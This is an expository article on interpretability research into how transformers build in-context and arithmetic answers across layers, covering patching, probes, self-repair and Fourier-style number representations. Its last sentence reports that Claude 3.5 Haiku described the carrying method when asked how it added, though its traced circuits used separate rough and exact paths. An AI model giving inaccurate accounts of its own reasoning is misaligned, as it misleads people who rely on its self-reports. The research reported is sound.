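# Parity learning in transformers: how a model's answer to an in-context task is built up across layers

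## What it means for an answer to form across layers

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to infer a rule from examples in its prompt and apply it to a new input. Given the pairs (86, 175), (13, 29) and (55, 113), and the start of a fourth, "(28,", a capable model can continue with 59, since the second number in each pair is twice the first plus three. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while it does this. The model computes the answer in one pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which alters its internal state.

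Researchers can read or overwrite that state after any layer, so they can investigate where the 59 comes from. The early layers may already contain a poor version of it, or it may turn up complete at some depth. Different layers may also work out different facts about it, for instance that it is odd and that it is near 60. The pairs above come from *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning* (2024), an online article that reports running them through Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and finding that part of the rule was in place some layers before the rest.

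### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, short runs of digits) and assigns each token a vector, meaning a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to the vector at every position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and layers affect one another by reading from it and adding to it. If r(ℓ) is the stream on entry to layer ℓ, then

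r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention part and m(ℓ) the output of its feed-forward part (many papers write MLP, for multilayer perceptron). The attention part works from r(ℓ), and the feed-forward part from r(ℓ) + a(ℓ). The final state is therefore the original token vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, note that this lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from single components.

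An attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information to a token position from earlier positions or from that position itself. The feed-forward part transforms the stream at each position separately. The answer to an in-context task comes from the stream at the last position, which at first holds only its own token, say a comma. Attention heads have to bring in anything the model uses about 28 or the three earlier pairs. After the last layer, a fixed map called the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A normalising step called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

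Elhage and colleagues add that information written to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, and that layers can write to different subspaces, which are separate sets of directions within the same vector. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of Llama-3-8B with 32 layers of 32 heads each, whose vector has 4,096 entries, leaving plenty of room for separate subspaces. One layer could write the rough size of an answer and another its parity without either disturbing the other, though experiments are needed to show whether trained models do this.

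### In-context tasks, linear relations and parity

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) gives a compact definition. A task is a function g, and the prompt is a list of n worked examples followed by a query:

(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), xₙ₊₁, with yᵢ = g(xᵢ) for each example.

The correct continuation is g(xₙ₊₁), but the prompt does not state g, so the same query can have different correct answers depending on the examples before it. *From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustration in which the letter c should give d after a → b and b → c, but C after a → A and b → B.

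Tasks differ in how easily the answer can be guessed from the query alone. Hu and colleagues point out that if the task is to name a celebrity's profession, "singer" is a fair guess for "Taylor Swift" even without examples. This doesn't work for numerical rules, because nothing about the number 28 indicates whether to double it or add seven.

A linear relation is a rule of the form y = ax + b, where a and b are fixed numbers. One example isn't enough to determine a and b, since (13, 29) fits both "double and add three" and "add sixteen". If the relation is linear, a second example determines both numbers. With (13, 29) and (86, 175), the slope a is (175 − 29)/(86 − 13) = 146/73 = 2, and the offset b is 29 − 2 × 13 = 3.

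This literature uses "parity" in three senses. One is whether a number is odd or even, so 59 has odd parity. If y = 2x + 3, y is always odd because 2x is even and 3 is odd, whereas the parity of y = 3x + 1 depends on x.

Bit parity is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. The string 1011 has three, so its parity is odd, which researchers write as 1. Bit parity equals the XOR of the bits, and flipping any single bit reverses it. A number's bit parity can differ from whether the number itself is odd or even. For example, 3 is odd, but its binary form, 11, has an even number of 1s. In hidden-subset parity, the in-context version, only some positions count, and the model has to infer which ones from labelled examples.

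A permutation, or reordering, is odd or even depending on how many swaps it takes. Turning ABC into BAC takes one swap, so that permutation is odd, while turning ABC into BCA takes two, so that one is even. When several reorderings are applied in sequence, the parity of the result is the sum of their parities modulo 2 (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025, *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*). Finding it is therefore a bit-parity problem with one bit per reordering. Five objects have 120 possible orders, 60 of each parity, so knowing the parity rules out half of them.

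### The rule and the answer

At a given layer, the stream may hold the rule (double and add three), the answer for this input (59), or some of each. Suppose a researcher tries to tell which by copying the last position's state at a middle layer from the run with query 28 into a second run, whose prompt has no examples and whose query is 40. The second run should produce 83 if the copied state holds the rule, and 59 if it holds the answer.

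In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave a model examples followed by a dummy query, took the state at the final arrow token after a middle layer, and inserted it at the same layer of a run that contained only the real query and an arrow. Since the state came from a different query, it could not contain the real answer. Across seven open models and 18 tasks, including next letter, French to English and country to capital, models given the inserted state kept around 80–90% of ordinary in-context accuracy. Without examples or an inserted state, they reached only 10–20%. The inserted state could also override examples in the prompt. When the prompt contained next-letter examples and the inserted state was for "convert to upper case", LLaMA's outputs matched the upper-case task 77% of the time. Hendel and colleagues left arithmetic reasoning problems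 open.

Jiang and colleagues traced the order of events across layers, mostly on letter and list tasks with 15 examples per prompt. Through the earlier layers, the model's state became better at making the model perform the task when moved into a prompt without examples, but the answer remained unreadable. In the later layers, the answer quickly became readable, and the state lost its ability to carry the rule to another prompt. The rule need not be stored in one place. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes rule information that is first found at the answer tokens of the separate examples and, in a factual-knowledge task, converges on a single vector only in later layers. It also reports that no single vector was sufficient for a categorisation task that needed several examples to determine the rule.

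The formation of an answer across layers is a different process from training. An answer forms within one pass through a model with fixed weights, in a fraction of a second. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over a very large number of steps, and researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments. Training produces the layer pattern. In Amber-6.7B, a model with public checkpoints, Jiang and colleagues found no layered structure at random initialisation. The division into rule-forming and answer-forming layers appeared and sharpened as training went on. Some theorists have suggested that the layers themselves perform something like gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, on the model's internal state instead of its weights. *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, presents a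 sceptical view of that idea.

### Four tools

A linear probe is a small model trained to read one quantity from the stream. The researcher runs the language model on many prompts for which the quantity is known, saves the state h at one layer, and fits a prediction of the form Wh + b (followed by softmax if the quantity is a category such as odd or even). The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on prompts that weren't used for fitting, and repeats the procedure at every layer to get a curve of accuracy by layer. For the running example, one would fit a regression for the size of y and a classifier for its parity. If every prompt follows y = 2x + 3, every answer is odd and the parity probe scores 100% by always choosing "odd", so the prompts also have to include rules such as y = 2x + 4, which gives even answers. A sound probe still shows only that the information is present at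 a layer, and later layers may never use it.

The logit lens, introduced by nostalgebraist in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, needs no training. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix directly to the state after an intermediate layer, which gives the probability the model would assign to each token if it stopped there. If the vocabulary contains 59 as a single token, a researcher can follow its rank from layer to layer. Adding up the probabilities of all the odd numbers also gives a rough parity reading. Early layers may store information in a form that the unembedding matrix does not fit, so *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) first fits a small linear correction for each layer.

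Activation patching changes the state instead of reading it. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain it as three runs in *PatchLens*, a tool for non-experts. The first run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields Paris, and the second uses "The Colosseum is in", which yields Rome. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the state at one layer and one position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to Paris, that piece of state contained enough of the difference between the two prompts to change the answer.

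The usual score is the normalised logit difference. Call the run that supplies the state clean and the run that receives it corrupted, and let LD be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. Then

NLD = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of zero means the patch had no effect, and a score of one means it fully restored the clean answer. For example, a clean prompt might have examples of y = 2x + 3 and a corrupted one examples of y = 2x + 4. With the query 28, the answers are 59 and 60. If LD is 4 in the clean run, −6 in the corrupted run and −1 after patching, the score is 5/10, or 0.5. What the score measures depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Here the two answers differ in parity but are almost the same size. If the corrupted examples followed y = 2x + 43 instead, the answers would be 59 and 99, which are both odd but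 far apart.

The token position of a patch matters as well as its layer. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) altered a word in family-relation puzzles, then patched that word and, separately, the last token. When patching the altered word still restores the original prediction, the information either has not yet moved to other tokens or reaches the last token directly from that word. Once patching the last token restores the prediction, the information has arrived there.

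Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. The simplest form sets the output of a head or a whole layer to zero, while mean-ablation replaces it with an average. Hu and colleagues, whose tasks all add some number k to the input, replace a head's output with its average over all values of k. This removes the head's information about the particular k but keeps whatever is common to all the tasks, such as the fact that the output should be a number. If performance falls, the model needed the lost information, but steady performance supports only a weaker conclusion, because another component may have supplied the same information.

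### Three accounts and what each predicts

In the oldest account, the model refines its answer gradually. nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to GPT-2 and saw nonsense or shallow guesses in the early layers, a "pretty good guess" somewhere in the middle, and adjustments after that. Belrose and colleagues used a corrected lens and also found that predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final one, with each layer doing better than the one before. If this account holds for a numerical answer, the error should fall steadily with depth, no single layer should account for most of the fall, and patching scores should climb in small steps.

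Ordinary text prediction may involve little refinement. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, call the process "guess-then-refine", but in their results for the model Pythia-6.9B, the first guesses seem to contain little to refine. After the first layer, more than 75% of top-ranked guesses were among the ten most common tokens in English text, compared with 33% of the final predictions, and later layers changed almost 80% of those common-token guesses. When a guess of "the" becomes "Paris", the model has replaced the guess rather than refined it. The distinction is easier to test with numbers, since 55 is measurably closer to 59 than 20 is.

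On the second account, the answer forms at one depth. Probes should perform at chance up to some layer and almost perfectly soon after it, and the patching score at the last position should rise from near zero to near one within a layer or two. The first post on the logit lens contains a case that looks like this. GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" in a sentence that echoed an earlier one. The word became the top prediction only in the very last layers, even though the repetition was already present in the input.

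Averages can hide such jumps. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that logit-lens accuracy for a 12-layer model, measured over 204,800 tokens, rises at almost every layer, from 3.0% after layer 0 to 39.0% after layer 11. This looks like refinement, but individual predictions in the same model behaved differently. "Lincoln" after "Abraham" ranked first at layer 0, "moon" overtook "planet" at layer 10, and "second", in a sentence about the speed of light, ranked first only at layer 11. If each answer jumps at a different layer, the average still rises smoothly, so testing the second account requires curves for single prompts. It also requires a graded measure, because the top-ranked token changes abruptly even when the underlying probabilities shift slowly.

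In the third account, the model computes separate parts of the answer and combines them later. If this is right, one property of the answer should be exact at a layer where another is still unknown. A mild version of this is common. Curth and colleagues used puzzles whose answers were always one of 14 family words. In every model they tested, the logit lens put very high probability on family words from about two-thirds of the way up the layers, and in several larger models that point came later for longer chains of relations. Gupta and colleagues found that models answering multiple-choice questions rank the valid options highest in the first half of the layers and choose between them in the second. They confirmed the switch by patching the state from a sentiment question into a question with options A to D. When they patched early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but past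 a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". The change was sharp, but by that depth the model had formed only the set of allowed answers and had not yet chosen one. One property can therefore change abruptly even if the answer forms in parts.

Invented readings for y = 2x + 3 at x = 28, in a model with 32 layers, make the differences concrete.

| After layer | Gradual refinement | Formation at one depth | Separate parts |
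|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40, give or take 20 | no better than chance | odd, size unknown |
| 14 | 55, give or take 6 | no better than chance | odd, between 50 and 70 |
| 20 | 58, give or take 2 | 59 | odd, between 50 and 70 |
| 26 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

Under gradual refinement, parity is settled last. An estimate of 58, give or take 2, covers three even numbers and two odd ones, and it determines whether the answer is odd only when the uncertainty falls below one. Finding roughly the right size first and the right parity later therefore fits refinement as well as it fits separate parts for size and parity. An experiment can distinguish the two accounts if it finds that parity is exact while the size is still off by more than one, or that a patch changes one property and leaves the other alone. Even then, results for the rule y = 2x + 3 are hard to interpret because every example answer in the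 prompt is odd, so a state that already encodes "odd" may reflect the examples alone, before the model has used the 28.

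## Llama-3-8B on y = 2x + 3: a rough doubling before the exact rule

The running example comes from an experiment in *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, published in August 2024. The prompt contains twelve pairs, one per line, including (28, 59), (86, 175) and (14, 31). The inputs lie between 13 and 94. Six are even and six are odd, but every answer is odd.

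The author ran Llama-3-8B once with the examples and once without, and copied the residual stream at one layer from the first run (the source) into the second (the receiver). Since the receiver's prompt has no examples, its later heads can't get the rule from the prompt, so any doubling in its output must come from the copied state. Repeating the patch at successive layers finds the earliest layer at which the copied state is enough to produce doubling. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) class this kind of patch as a test of sufficiency. They add that a component copied from layer N already includes the effects of every earlier layer. A first success at layer 12 therefore doesn't identify which of the earlier layers produced the doubling.

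### From layer 12 to layer 16

In the intact model, patching first worked at layer 12, where the receiver's answers were roughly 2x. For a query of 40, that means an answer near 80, while the full rule gives 83.

The author next ablated all 64 attention heads in layers 10 and 11 of the source run, out of 1,024 in the model. The source run's own answer hardly changed, but patching now failed until layer 14, and some heads in layer 13 were attending very strongly. After the author ablated layer 13 as well, patching failed until layer 16, and heads in layer 15 became strongly active.

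When layer 15 was ablated too, the source run still reached the correct answer, but no patch at any layer produced "about 2x". Instead, the receiver gave almost exactly the source run's answer. For a source query of 28, it gave about 59 whatever its own query was, so the patched state now behaved like an answer rather than a rule.

The author's explanation is that, with so many heads removed, information about the task arrives late, when the source state already contains the value of x. The copied state then holds both the task information and x, so it yields the source's result. This fits the order that Jiang and colleagues found on letter and list tasks, where the state loses its ability to carry a rule as the answer becomes readable. Probing for the source's x at layers 12, 14 and 16 could test the explanation, but the author did not do this.

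"Almost exactly" also doesn't specify whether the outputs have the right parity. If the correct answer is 59, an output of 58 is closer than 57 but has the wrong parity. The author writes that parity "is learnt after this", but gives no outputs or counts to support it. The author also doesn't report the layer at which patching the intact model first gives exactly 2x + 3.

### Separate features, added together

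The author's hypothesis, a version of the separate-parts account, is that the model assembles the rule by adding features, which are directions in the residual stream that each represent one property. One feature represents "the output is a number", another "the output is odd", and another "the output is about 2x". Different layers could supply these features because each is added separately.

These features leave several possible answers. For x = 28, "about 2x" puts the answer near 56, and oddness then leaves 53, 55, 57 and 59 as reasonable candidates. The author suggests that the model maps the sum of the features, together with its information about x, to 2x + 3. This step would have to select the offset of 3, since 2x + 1 and 2x + 5 are also odd and close to 2x, but the hypothesis doesn't explain how.

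Only "about 2x" is supported by an observation. The author never tested the oddness feature, for example with a probe, a count of odd and even outputs, or a patch that changes only parity. The write-up covers one rule in one model and gives no error rates. For a query of 40, the outputs 80, 81 and 82 would all count as "about 2x", so the layer-12 result does not show whether parity is present at that point.

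The hypothesis also includes an account of how the twelve examples add up. Let A be the probability the model gives to the correct answer, B the probability it gives to the incorrect one, and c the weight that one example lends to the correct side. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives new values A′ and B′ after each example:

A′ = Ac / (Ac + B(1 − c))

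B′ = B(1 − c) / (Ac + B(1 − c))

The published formula for B′ has c − 1 in its numerator where it should have 1 − c. This is a slip, since c is less than 1 and the printed version would make B′ negative. Dividing one corrected line by the other and taking logarithms gives, after n examples,

log(Aₙ/Bₙ) = log(A₀/B₀) + n · log(c/(1 − c))

Each example adds the same amount to the log-odds. If A starts at 1% and c is 0.8, each example multiplies the odds by four, so A reaches 39% after three examples, 72% after four, and 98% after six.

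Sums of logarithms suit a transformer because its layers add to the residual stream and the final softmax normalises the result. The author suggests that one head brings x to the position of its y, and a feed-forward part turns the two numbers into a set of candidate rules, each weighted by the evidence for it. A later head would then carry these candidates to the position where the model must predict the next y. As evidence, the author reports that the most important of the ablated heads had roughly the expected attention patterns. However, these patterns only show where a head reads from, not what it writes, and the author ran no experiment on the feed-forward parts.

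The constant increment is also problematic because a single head's attention weights sum to one. A head that reads ten matching examples therefore averages them, and the average of ten identical messages is the same message. The total can still grow as the examples draw attention away from other tokens, but it should level off.

Behavioural measurements also suggest that evidence accumulates in log-odds, but not by a fixed amount per example. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a particular personality. They modelled the log-odds as a constant plus γN^(1−α), where N is the number of examples, γ sets the scale and α makes each further example count for less. With α at 0.5, four examples would count for twice as much as one.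 The formula's predictions correlated with held-out results at 0.98. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found updates that resemble Bayes' rule with older evidence discounted. In *BayesBench* (2026), models predicting flips of a biased coin usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too near the middle, and larger ones frequently became too confident.

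Even a perfect Bayesian fit would show little about parity. A model could weigh whole rules against each other, such as "2x + 3" against "x + 31", and add up the evidence exactly as in the formula, without having separate features for size and oddness.

### Self-repair and backup heads

The move from layer 12 to 14 to 16 looks like self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablated one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes an early case in GPT-2 small. The model has to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three "name mover" heads do much of the copying of "Mary" to the output, but knocking out all three lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a somewhat larger drop on the same task,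 0.28 from an initial 2.57, or about 11%. When they removed the three heads together with eight known backups, the drop was 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each head alone.

Larger models also compensate for ablated layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it recalled facts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses offset about 70% of the drop the ablation caused.

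Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair across several model families on ordinary text, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Some of it happens without any other head, because ablation tends to shrink the residual stream and the final normalisation then scales up what is left. They roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. Replacing a head's output with zeros can distort the rescaling badly, and the Llama-3-8B write-up doesn't specify which form of ablation it used.

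Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on. Gong and colleagues treat them as dormant, with little effect until the primary heads are removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are always active. They tested four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on true-or-false questions and gradually reduced a key signal instead of deleting it. If a backup switched on, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. For 68 of the 81 downstream components they tested, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those opposed the signal even in the intact model. On this view, an ablation reduces opposition that was already there. *Copy Suppression* (2023) partly fits this view, since it attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that normally work against the correct name. But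 Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from a single task, so numerical rules may not behave the same way.

For y = 2x + 3, the disagreement affects how to interpret the layer 12 result. The heads in layer 13 may take over only when layers 10 and 11 fail, or they may write the rule in every run. Patching would then miss their contribution in the intact model, because it identifies only the first layer that suffices. The second reading has some support from Hu and colleagues, who traced the instruction-tuned model's ability to infer an added number to three heads in layers 13 and 15. Either way, a usable rough rule first becomes available at layer 12 in the intact model, and at layers 14 and 16 in damaged ones.

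Gong and colleagues' method could help settle this. They measure the damage from ablating a head while the primary heads are in place, measure it again with the primary heads removed, and rank heads by how much the damage grows. In GPT-2 small, this ranked a known backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method using only the intact model.

The write-up of the Llama-3-8B experiment also takes the redundancy as weak support for the hypothesis in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) that induction heads drive in-context learning. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found some support for the hypothesis in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, where ablating a few induction heads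 in Llama-3-8B and another model cut performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%. But Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared head types in 12 models and found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on heads that encode the task as a whole. Rushing and Nanda also remark, anecdotally, that induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, which would count against the redundant heads here being induction heads.

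### Scoring size and oddness separately

The same patches could test the oddness feature if someone recorded two scores at every layer, one for the size of the output and one for its parity. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) has a suitable formula for size, devised for ordinary addition:

E = |o* − o| / |o′ − o|

Here o is the output before patching, o* is the output after it, and o′ is the output that a complete transfer would produce. Suppose the receiver's query is 40, its unpatched answer is 41, and the rule would give 83. A patched output of 82 scores 41/42, or 0.98, on size but has the wrong parity, while an output of 79 scores only 0.90 but has the right parity. The absolute error, |o* − 83|, should be reported alongside the ratio, because the ratio becomes unstable when the unpatched answer is close to the target. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in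 LLMs* (2026) reports this kind of error by layer for ordinary addition. The error falls markedly at layer 28, but the correct result appears only later.

Like a parity probe, the parity score needs more varied rules than y = 2x + 3, which gives only odd answers for integer inputs. A rule such as y = 3x + 1 gives both odd and even answers, and would also distinguish a copied answer from a copied rule. With a source query of 28 and a receiver query of 41, copying the source's answer would give 85, while applying the copied rule to the receiver's query would give 124. Comparing y = 2x + 3 with y = 2x + 5 would test the offset, which can't be determined from an answer's size or oddness.

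If the author is right that the features are separate, nearly all patched outputs at some layers should have the correct parity, while many are still off by two, four or six.

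## Ordinary addition: approximate size and exact remainder computed separately

A prompt that asks for 28 + 31 states the operation, so researchers can study how the answer forms without first working out how the model inferred the task. Addition also offers the clearest evidence that a model can compute an answer's approximate size and its last digit separately. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, removed one kind of signal from a model, which then missed sums by 10, 50 or 100 but still gave the right last digit. When they removed another kind, the model's errors were smaller than six. Both effects depend on how language models represent numbers.

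### Numbers as waves

A wave of period T represents a number n by two values, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, like the tip of a clock hand that goes round once every T numbers. With a period of 10, each step of one turns the hand by 36°. The numbers 9, 19 and 59 all land at 324°, so the hand's position gives the last digit but not the number's size. With a period of 100, each step turns the hand by only 3.6°, so its position shows roughly where a number lies between 0 and 99 but barely separates 59 from 60. With a period of 2, the cosine is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, while the sine is always zero, so a single direction in the residual stream can carry parity.

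A model that stores numbers this way can add them by adding angles. For 28 + 31:

| Period | Angle of 28 | Angle of 31 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.8° | 111.6° | 212.4° | 59, if the angle is exact |
| 10 | 288° | 36° | 324° | last digit 9 |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |

Suppose the long wave is slightly off and points to 60. The nearest numbers ending in 9 are 49, 59 and 69, and 59 is the closest. Because these numbers are ten apart, the size estimate only has to be right to within five. Parity alone would not be enough to identify the answer, because 59 and 61 are both odd and equally far from 60.

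Each wave can raise the scores of the numbers that fit it and lower the others, and the residual stream adds up these contributions, so the model doesn't have to eliminate candidates one at a time. In the next table, each wave's contribution to a candidate's score is the cosine of the candidate's angular distance from that wave's peak. The long wave peaks at 60, the two short waves peak at 59, and all three have equal weight.

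| Candidate | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.77 |
| 58 | 0.99 | 0.81 | −1 | 0.80 |
| 59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.81 | −1 | 0.81 |
| 61 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1 | 2.31 |
| 69 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.84 |

The right answer scores highest even though the long wave peaks at 60. The second-highest score is for 69, so a model that works like this should often be wrong by exactly ten.

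### Size and remainder in GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues studied GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in one of five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then answered 99.74% of held-out problems correctly.

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to read a prediction from every layer, then counted how often it was exact, within 2 of the correct sum, or within 10. Between layers 20 and 30, few predictions were exact but many were within 10, and the exact answer came in later layers. The group describes this as approximation followed by refinement. The curves alone would fit the account in which the model builds its answer gradually.

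The outputs of single components, however, suggest that the model computes a sum's approximate size and its remainders separately. Applied to one attention or feed-forward output, the logit lens shows which numbers that component promotes. For 15 + 93, some components promoted all numbers near 108, while others promoted every number that shared a remainder with 108, whatever its size. The feed-forward part of layer 33 promoted even numbers, and the attention part of layer 40 promoted numbers with the same remainder as 108 on division by 5 and 10. Over the whole test set, the strongest short-period waves in the logits from the last third of the layers had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (At whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every five, so it also encodes the remainder on division by 5.) The feed-forward parts also produced strong long-period waves, but the attention parts did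 not.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the short waves (periods of up to about 10) or the long waves from the components' outputs. Without this filtering, accuracy was 99.7%.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From feed-forward only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainder) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's estimate of a sum's approximate size depends almost entirely on the feed-forward parts. Its calculation of the remainder depends more on attention, but the feed-forward parts must contribute too, because removing short waves from both did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

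The kinds of error, more than the accuracy figures, suggest that the model computes a sum's approximate size and its last digit separately. Removing long waves from the feed-forward parts left the model's answers off by multiples of ten. Removing short waves from attention left them close to the right sum but often with the wrong last digit. If the model gradually refined a single estimate, damage should spoil the last digit first, and an answer off by 50 would end in the right digit only by chance.

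In a further test, Zhou and colleagues kept only the period-2 wave, and the model's predictions had the right parity 99.59% of the time. When they kept only the period-520 wave, the longest, the model was wrong more than 96% of the time, but its predictions clustered in a bell curve around the right sum. However, the filter removes only what would show up in the scores for number tokens, so later layers could still have used other information about size when they computed parity.

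The short waves come from pretraining on ordinary text. GPT-2-XL trained on addition from random weights had none and reached only 94.44% accuracy. Its predictions all fell within 2 of the right sum, but many were off by one, which gives the wrong parity. A single feed-forward part, in layer 40, determined its answer. A model can therefore learn addition without computing the remainder separately, though less accurately. The smaller GPT-2, also trained from random weights, reached 53.95%. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained number vectors and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in each of five runs.

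Fine-tuning might still have exaggerated the split, so the researchers also tested models without fine-tuning them. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-2 four worked examples before each sum. The models' outputs contained waves with the same periods, and 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of ten.

### The helix and the clock

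Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied addition in three pretrained models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B) without fine-tuning them. They modelled the state at a number's token as a straight line for size plus circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix. It describes a number with nine values, whereas GPT-J's full vector has 4,096.

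To test whether the model uses this helix, they patched the nine-value reconstruction of a number into a run with a different number. In GPT-J, at the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21. Patching the full original state raised it by 8.34, and a standard nine-value compression that doesn't assume waves raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Deleting the helix directions from the state hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole state.

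For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they propose a sequence they call the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on one-layer transformers:

1. The tokens for a and b each hold a helix for their own number.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Feed-forward parts in layers 14–18 build the helix for a + b.
4. Feed-forward parts in layers 19–27, with a few heads, turn that helix into scores for the answer.

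The third step could use the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, but Kantamneni and Tegmark were unable to find this calculation in the model.

Their results confirm the waves but differ on which parts of the model do the addition. In GPT-J, attention mostly moves the two numbers, and feed-forward parts compute both the approximate size and the remainder. The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured what each part adds to the final scores. Five of the 20 most important heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 24–26, pass on a sum that earlier layers have already computed, so by that measure they would seem to supply the remainder.

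GPT-J's mistakes match the table of candidates above. When it gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The low errors were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten, which suggests that a failure to carry didn't cause them. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the final step, in which the model turns the helix into scores. They also tested whether size alone would be enough to add correctly. A straight line fitted the number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but for answers below 100, adding along it gave the right sum less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J.

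The evidence on parity has two weaknesses. The period-2 wave appears clearly in an analysis of 360 consecutive numbers but disappears with 361, although the patching tests and individual neurons suggest that the model uses it. The sum's helix also combines all four periods, so the fits don't show whether the model computes size before parity. In Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model in the y = 2x + 3 experiment, the helix for the sum explained less than in the other two models, so Llama-3.1-8B probably uses additional methods.

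### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar split with a method that doesn't assume waves. In *Circuit Tracing*, they trained a more readable substitute for a model's feed-forward parts, built from features that each respond to a recognisable property, and then traced how the features influence one another on a given prompt.

For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths. On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5, through something like a memorised table of one-digit sums. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When asked how it found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

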